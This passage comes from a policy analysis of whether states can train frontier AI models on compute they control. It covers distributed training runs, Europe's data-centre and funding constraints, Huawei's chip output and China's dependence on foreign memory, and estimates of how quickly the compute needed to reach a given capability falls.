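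The same researchers mixed two generations of Google's TPUs, one 18% slower than the other, and added random differences in speed. When the central program accepted updates as soon as any one group was ready, average scores fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Waiting briefly for more groups to send updates raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0, without leaving any chips idle. Mixing chips therefore looks manageable, at least when one company makes all of them.

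### The largest distributed runs

Google has disclosed that it trained Gemini across several data centres, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest early Gemini model took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so frontier developers have already used several sites to train one large model. Nvidia has also shown that its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model can be trained across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart with little loss of performance, AIgazine reports. In both cases, though, a single company ran the training.

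Runs that combine chips from many owners have been much smaller. The largest completed run with good documentation is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which used ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed at least eight B200s each. They repeatedly trained for 20 minutes, compressed their updates more than 146-fold and exchanged them in about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

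Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for K2, two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. It did worse than both on some other tests, and after further training its chat version scored 63.9 on school mathematics, compared with 79.0 for K2. The comparison suggests that distributed training reduced quality only a little. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is far below the best models of 2026.

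Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided a model's layers among 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, so that no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. The 40-day run achieved 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. No contributor held the complete weights. If a group of states used this method, it might prevent one member from taking the model, but no member could run it alone if the others withdrew, which defeats much of the purpose of sovereignty.

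Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but it is an early training run, not a finished model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that its developer puts the speed at roughly 65% of an equivalent data centre's. The run used only 48 A100s in five US data centres, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*.

| Run | Parameters | Chips and sites | Training FLOP | Reported loss |
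|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s on three continents | 6 × 10^22 | Chips idle 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each | 5 × 10^23 | Chips idle 5.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors | 3 × 10^22 | 37% less efficient |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 A100s at five sites | Early run only | About 35% slower |
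| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four US regions | Not disclosed | 0.3 points on benchmarks in related tests |
| Three public supercomputers | 0.6 billion | Finland, the Netherlands and the US | Very small | Perplexity of 34.7, up from 28.2 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions to train a 12-billion-parameter model. Existing connections between data centres can often provide that much bandwidth. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

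The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to what European governments would have to do. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on LUMI, Snellius and the American supercomputer Frontier, which are up to 7,400 kilometres apart. An earlier run on LUMI and Snellius took almost 20 hours and reached a perplexity of 37.5 (lower is better). Conventional training on Snellius alone took under six hours and reached 28.2.

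Some of the causes are fixable. Each exchange took about 110 seconds, so increasing the steps per round from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of total time spent on exchanges from 32% to 5.7%. When LUMI and Snellius had equal amounts of work, Snellius finished early and sat idle for 75% of each round's computing phase. Giving it five times as much work per step cut this to 8%. A central coordinator assigned each site small blocks of text and took them back if the site stopped responding. Sites dropped out four times, and the system neither lost nor repeated any text.

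The loss in quality is more worrying. Douillard and colleagues found that Decoupled DiLoCo matched conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and that it compares better as models grow, so results from the tiny model trained on the three supercomputers may overstate the problem. Google also had uniform software, its own network and researchers who had worked on the method for years. A European consortium's first result would probably fall between Google's and that of the three supercomputers. Palanciyan and colleagues call cross-site training "operational rather than competitive", because its value is in using separate allocations.

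Scale is the other uncertainty. Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the computing power used for training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It doubts that these runs will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers are unlikely to contribute enough chips. Governments have an easier task here because they could connect a few large clusters by dedicated fibre, and they know who their partners are.

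Reinforcement learning is much easier to spread out than the initial training, because many sites can generate attempts at problems while one central cluster updates the model. Prime Intellect, the developer of INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines to train a later model this way, according to Epoch AI. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. A group of states could therefore do the initial training on its best cluster and use the smaller ones for reinforcement learning, and later for serving users.

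### Does Europe lack chips, or money and customers?

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training would substantially ease two of Europe's three bottlenecks. It would help with electricity, because utilities are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one very large one, and the sites can wait in several countries' grid-connection queues at once. If the 3.2 million H100-equivalents planned for 2030 were all B200s, they would draw about 2.6 gigawatts, which is a very large load for one site but 130 megawatts each if split among 20. Distributed training would also help politically, because more countries could host part of the project. It would not give Europe more chips, though it could make the chips Europe has usable for a frontier training run.

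*Can Europe train a frontier AI model on the compute it owns?* (smashini, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It presents EuroMesh, an open-source calculation from June 2026 that combines an inventory of EuroHPC's machines with data on how long new data centres wait for a grid connection, and concludes that joining up existing public machines is better than waiting years for a gigawatt site. This is plausible as a comparison of dates, but it assumes that methods like DiLoCo work at a scale nobody has tested across separate public machines. The training time also depends on how many hours on those machines governments would give up. With a tenth of the capacity in RAND's count, the 24-day run would take eight months, or a year including the loss from splitting it across eight sites.

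For a fixed target of 10^26 FLOP, Europe may not need distributed training. The Munich cluster could do the whole run in about four months at 40% utilisation, or in just over seven at SK Telecom's utilisation, but it lacks an owner willing to devote it to one model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how the Soofi project trained its model there in spring 2026. The project used at most 512 of the 10,000 chips, and averaged about 210 (253,000 chip-hours over 50 days). If each chip ran as fast as the B200s on which SK Telecom trained its later model, A.X K2, the total was roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Reserving the full cluster for a few months would be expensive, but technically simpler than joining up supercomputers in several countries.

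Sieker objects that Europe has too few customers for the gigafactories. He argues that only leading AI developers need such large clusters, and he counts just one in Europe, the French company Mistral. Of the 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by October 2025, Mistral made two and US developers made 28. He recommends that the gigafactories serve many smaller users instead and that applicants have to show how much demand they expect. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele name lack of capital as the main reason Europe trails the United States and China.

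The shortage of compute at OpenEuroLLM is compatible with Sieker's argument, because public research projects don't pay market prices. Europe can have long queues for free computing time and still have too few paying customers for a new data centre. But the case for the gigafactories has grown stronger since he wrote, because agents have greatly increased demand for inference and governments saw in June 2026 how quickly they could lose access to American models. A gigafactory that served ministries and companies could pay for itself without a frontier developer, although it would then have fewer chips free for training.

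The objection is harder to answer for a state or group of states that wants to keep pace with the frontier. Such a state or group would need a developer able to use the chips and enough money to replace them every few years. Europe 2031 projects that even if Europe had decided in 2026 to build much more computing capacity, most of the addition would not open until 2030 or 2031. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht thinks that Europe lacks both a frontier developer and the compute to train a model, and proposes a coalition of liberal democracies that could include Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Distributed training would make such a coalition more practical because each member could keep its cluster at home. But the members would still buy most of their chips from American companies, and Leicht thinks they could face pressure over trade and security as well as AI.

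## Whether a state can make its own chips: the evidence from China

All the plans described so far depend on buying chips abroad, mostly from American companies. A state that was sovereign in the strictest sense would also make its own chips, so that no exporter could stop it from replacing or adding to them. China has the strongest reason to try, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. China also has a huge electronics industry and a government willing to pay, so if it cannot make its own chips, most other states have little chance of doing so.

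### From design to finished chip

A company designs the chip using specialised software. A factory then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines etch material away or add more. Memory makers separately produce the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant joins it to the processor.

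| Stage | Leading suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and AMD (US) | Huawei, Cambricon and others, with less mature software |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older ASML machines, but not the most advanced ones |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, at about half TSMC's transistor density |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC, at an early stage |
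| Packaging | TSMC | Long experience, at firms such as JCET and Tongfu |

No country has all of this. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) identifies nine core countries in the chain. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which are of little use to a country without a company like TSMC. Chips that TSMC makes in Arizona often go to Taiwan for packaging, according to a post on SemiWiki. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy Rhodium Group rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and China as dominant in critical raw materials, so each side can hurt the other.

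### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s in peak speed. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's by that measure, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range.

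The researchers estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because they think memory limits production. One source is the stockpile of about 13 million foreign HBM stacks that Chinese firms built up before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including those lost to faulty packaging. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each, of which about 280,000 would work. HBM smuggled in during 2025 reduced how much of the stockpile Huawei needed, leaving enough for another 150,000.

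The table gives the full estimate by memory source. The last column converts Epoch AI's chip counts using the published speeds, and its total is within about 1% of Epoch AI's own total.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
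| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

On these figures, about 500,000 H100-equivalents would have Chinese memory, but only 120,000 would have Chinese HBM. The second figure may be too high. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says CXMT makes only small quantities of an advanced type of HBM. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, and that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. If that HBM is foreign, Huawei's output stays the same but less of it is sovereign.

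An earlier estimate is similar. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire assumed that Huawei might make as many as two million chips in 2026, and still put its output at only 4% of Nvidia's.

### The ceiling on transistor density

Export controls stop China from importing the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to be ready before then.

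Huawei can make up for low density by using more silicon, but large chips are harder to make. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of working chips falls exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, a 137 mm² phone processor has a yield of 70%, and an 800 mm² AI processor with the same density of defects would have a yield of 12%. By the same formula, each of the two 665 mm² pieces of silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a yield of 18%, and the 400 mm² pieces in the newer Ascend 950 would each have a yield of 35%. Huawei probably made the 950's pieces smaller for this reason, even though the 950 is slower than the 910C. In 8-bit calculation, the 950 has about half the speed of the four-year-old H100.

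Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, mainly by packaging more silicon together. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would come close to the Nvidia B200 of late 2024. After that, Huawei hopes to stack processors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser silicon.

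Stacking needs machines that align and bond silicon very precisely. US controls do not cover most of these machines, but they come mainly from foreign companies such as EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei's use of stacking to get around the lithography controls therefore creates a new dependence on foreign suppliers, unless Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, which unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026, catch up in time.

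### Output to 2030, with and without foreign memory

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. For later years, its main projection counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It uses forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. In the projection, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

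| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 880,000 | Less than 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

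The smuggling scenario is deliberately implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 scenario is a rough calculation that assumes Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026.

Memory should be less of a problem by 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falls from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing speed of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The 2028 gap is only about 32-fold in memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is generating answers.

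The fall from 4% to 1% is misleading because the 2026 figure includes chips with slower memory and the 2028 figure doesn't. If Huawei still made 750,000 chips like the 950PR in 2028, its output that year would be almost 40% higher. For a state with a fixed target, absolute output is also what matters. Output with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years, or nearly threefold a year, slightly faster than world chip sales have grown recently. China could fall further behind Nvidia in absolute terms and still have far more of its own computing power than it has today.

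### Foreign parts and smuggled chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculating how much heat they could remove. They then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

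That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which has grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the Chinese site uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. This is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, so the higher power use is less of a problem there than it would be in most countries.

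Horinger is not purely Chinese either. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found a processor made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC in violation of export controls. SMIC made some of Huawei's processors, but Chinese HBM was so scarce that nearly every Ascend chip sold by the end of 2025 probably contained foreign memory.

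China also has a large number of smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers made two separate estimates and combined them:

- **Diversion.** They added up the chips that indictments and news reports say left the legal supply chain, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The median was 530,000.
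- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one probably sells, and added an allowance for buyers who do without a dealer. The median was 700,000.

The two figures are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what nobody has detected. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

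Legal imports could soon matter more than smuggling or domestic production. In December 2025, the US government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire considers sales of three million H200s in 2026, which would provide more than three times Huawei's estimated output for that year. These chips would give Chinese developers what they need most, but the supply would again depend on a US government decision.

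### Twenty-seven training runs on paper

A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. In theory, Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for 27 such runs at once, and the chips with Chinese HBM alone would be enough for three. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Even a country with chips this weak and scarce therefore has enough of them to train a model of that size.

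The real number of runs is much lower than 27. Half of Huawei's chips this year are 950PRs, which are designed for processing prompts and have less than half the H100's memory bandwidth. The other chips have enough capacity for 15 runs. If utilisation is 21%, as it was for SK Telecom's A.X K1, that falls to about eight. If a developer also needs four times as much computing power for experiments as for the final run, as in the earlier illustration, the capacity for eight runs is enough for only one or two complete development programmes.

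Utilisation could be lower still. The Ascend 910C's peak speed is 76% of the H100's, but in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek it reached only about 60% of the H100's performance. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, is less mature, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

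The chips also have many owners. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that China's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP a year, a hundred times the run discussed here. But they doubted this was enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared the chips and used many of them to serve customers. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

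This may be changing, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as the 910C, the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 77 days at 40% utilisation, or in about five months at SK Telecom's utilisation rate.

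Weak domestic chips are a bigger obstacle to research and deployment. Huawei's entire output for 2026 amounts to about half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Based on peak speed and the earlier estimates for a model like Kimi K3, that output could support light use of agents by roughly 35 to 100 million people, in a country of 1.4 billion. This would be more than enough for a government that wanted a domestic model for its ministries, but not for one that wanted agents throughout its economy.

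### The case for a faster catch-up

Chinese companies and officials are more optimistic. Huawei's Atlas 950 system, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei also plans clusters of 500,000 and later a million chips, and told CGTN (2025) that these would outperform every other cluster on the market. But 500,000 Ascend 950s have about the same peak speed as 250,000 H100s, which is a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity today. A cluster of that size would also use a third of Huawei's production this year.

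Epoch AI agrees that large systems are Huawei's greatest strength, but objects that 8,192 chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once. Messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge this, such as how fast one half of the system can send data to the other.

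Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The earlier release does not give Huawei more memory, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) still finds a 25-fold gap in total output after accounting for the new schedule.

China's heavy spending is probably the strongest reason to expect a faster catch-up. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking equipment, partly to copy it, and that a state fund invested $2 billion in CXMT. SMIC can already make enough processors for millions of Ascend chips a year. Japan and the Netherlands have often followed US export controls months late or not at all, which gave Chinese factories time to stockpile machines. But Epoch AI already assumes enormous investment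 in memory in its 2030 scenario, and it still puts Huawei's output at less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 level.

Past forecasts have tended to underestimate Huawei. The US government expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei alone made 800,000. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million in 2026 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. But Huawei beat these forecasts largely by using foreign parts and slower memory, which doesn't show that it can make advanced chips alone. The projections for 2028 could easily be too low by a factor of two or three. If so, China could do much more with its own chips, but the comparison with Nvidia would barely change.

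### Taiwan, and what other countries could make

A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the world's advanced processors. A 2022 industry report forecast that US output would fall by 11% if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving, according to TechSpot. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise with US officials and companies in which participants found no good short-term options. China is also vulnerable, despite its efforts. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. For example, Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi still have their processors made at TSMC.

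Stockpiling chips is cheaper protection than building a domestic industry because installed chips would keep working, but a stockpile loses value as newer chips appear.

Other countries have important parts of the chain, but none has the whole of it:

- **South Korea** comes closest. SK Hynix and Samsung dominate HBM, and Samsung also makes processors. The country would still need foreign lithography machines and a chip design with good software.
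- **Japan** makes much of the equipment for etching, thinning and cutting wafers, at companies such as Tokyo Electron and DISCO. It has no large producer of HBM and no established producer of leading AI processors.
- **Europe** has ASML, Besi and EV Group, but no company that makes advanced AI processors or HBM in volume.

Together they could cover most stages, and each could threaten to withhold something the others need. That gives them bargaining power with the United States and Taiwan, but they could not quickly turn it into a supply of chips. They also cannot count on Huawei as an alternative supplier. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make.

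## How fast a given capability becomes cheaper to train

A state that can neither make chips nor buy many more can still train better models over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. Estimates of how much the required computing power falls each year range from about a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Over two years, the low estimate would reduce it by a factor of 9 and the high one by a factor of 3,600, so a government's plans can depend heavily on which estimate it accepts.

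### Comparing equally capable models

The basic method is to compare the compute used to train two equally capable models from different dates. If a model from 2025 matches one from 2024 with a sixth of the training FLOP, methods have improved sixfold in a year. A 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

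Good matches are hard to find. Old models score close to zero on new tests and new models score close to 100% on old ones, so two models a few years apart may have no informative test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability increases:

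score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because models of neighbouring generations share some benchmarks, the 1,324 scores in the data make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. On this scale, GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step separates better methods from larger training runs:

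C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The number k shows how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a recipe, so compute alone should explain the differences between them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was:

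e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold estimate is very uncertain because k comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family gives a fourfold saving and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the confidence intervals run from no improvement to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold. That version arguably suits a state better, since a state that is catching up would want to copy the most efficient recipe available.

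The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from the research group MIT FutureTech, casts doubt on this. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the evidence. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10^18. If the pattern holds, some of the apparently steady invention came from running a few old ideas at larger scale, and a state with a small cluster would gain less from better methods than the leaders.

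### The case for sixtyfold

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) addresses a follower's situation more directly, asking how quickly the minimum compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first reaches it. This "catch-up" rate could be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

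Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks and split it into levels five points apart. At each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The compute needed to reach a given level fell about 57-fold a year by a weighted average of the lines, and 16-fold a year by the median. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba support a decline of this size. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to 40-fold a year.

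The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. That drop reflects the unusually large amount of compute xAI had used rather than a week's improvement in methods. One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model trained with heavy compute, accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

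Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. Developers of later models have had more time to aim their training at well-known tests, and test questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If followers really need nine months to match a leader but appear to need five on public benchmarks, a true catch-up rate of tenfold a year would look like sixtyfold.

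Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B was cheaper to train than its predecessor but more expensive to run, because it wrote many more tokens. A state with few chips could train such a model but struggle to serve it to users.

The third objection concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled. Scher kept them, reasoning that followers will normally have stronger models to learn from.

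That reasonably describes how followers work, but it obscures their dependence on the models they distill. A state distilling a closed American model would have lost access to it in June 2026, as everyone else did. An open-weight teacher model is safer, though distillation mainly makes existing capabilities cheaper and does little to help a follower surpass them. SK Telecom's A.X K2 beat A.X K1 with about a fifth less compute, partly because stronger open-weight models had helped generate its training text.

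Scher and his critic ended up with similar estimates. Scher estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. For matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later, he predicted a 20-fold reduction and his critic predicted about 13-fold. The critic also agreed that threefold is too low for a developer that is catching up. Epoch AI's review gives a central estimate of about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. Tenfold seems a sensible central figure for a follower with good open-weight models to learn from, though a cautious government would check that its plan still works at threefold.

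### Three costs that fall at different speeds

Reports of AI getting cheaper often mix up the compute needed for training, the price of hardware and the cost of running a model.

Hardware prices fall slowest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling of computing speed per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Nvidia's recent prices fit this fairly well, since a B200 costs about 40% less per H100-equivalent than an H100, which is two years older. Savings in hardware and in training compute multiply, so a sixfold saving in compute over a year becomes about an 8.5-fold saving in dollars.

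The cost of running a model at a fixed level of capability has fallen much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

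That example is unusually dramatic. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of capability, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors arrive. One reader pointed out that prices may also be below cost if investors are covering a developer's losses.

| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | What the figure includes |
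|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a model to a fixed level | About 6-fold, or 10- to 20-fold for followers | Better methods and data, and for followers also distillation |
| Hardware of a fixed computing speed | About 1.4-fold | Better chip design and manufacturing |
| Running a model at a fixed level | About 13-fold | Better models and software, cheaper hardware, and competition |

The 13-fold figure does not apply to training, and it already includes the fall in hardware prices, so the two should not be multiplied. A state that owns its chips also gains nothing when a cloud company cuts its margin. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) is a better guide for such a state. It found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The decline was about threefold a year after limiting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and removing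 the fall in hardware prices. At that rate, chips that serve one ministry today could serve three of the same size next year at the same quality, if someone publishes the more efficient model.

Even a single consumer graphics card can run open-weight models that trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### What efficiency gives followers and leaders

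Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better efficiency, adapting an idea from Tucker and colleagues' *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Through the "access effect", more actors can reach a given level of capability because it takes less investment than before. Through the "performance effect", every actor can reach a higher level with the investment it already makes.

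The access effect helps a state with a fixed target. Suppose it wants to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. This would take 32,500 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The table shows how many H100s it would need if it waited. The last column shows how long it would have to wait before a cluster the size of SK Telecom's, with 1,536 chips, could train a matching model in 90 days.

| Yearly saving in compute | H100s needed after one year | H100s needed after two years | Wait for a cluster of 1,536 |
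|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,800 | 3,600 | 33 months |
| 6-fold | 5,400 | 900 | 20 months |
| 10-fold | 3,250 | 325 | 16 months |
| 20-fold | 1,600 | 80 | 12 months |

At the sixfold rate, the hardware for the run would cost about $39 million instead of $1.4 billion after two years, even if chip prices did not fall. At the 21% utilisation SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1, the waits in the last column would be three to seven months longer. These figures cover only the final run, but they still imply that many governments could train a model the size of 2026's frontier models before the end of the decade.

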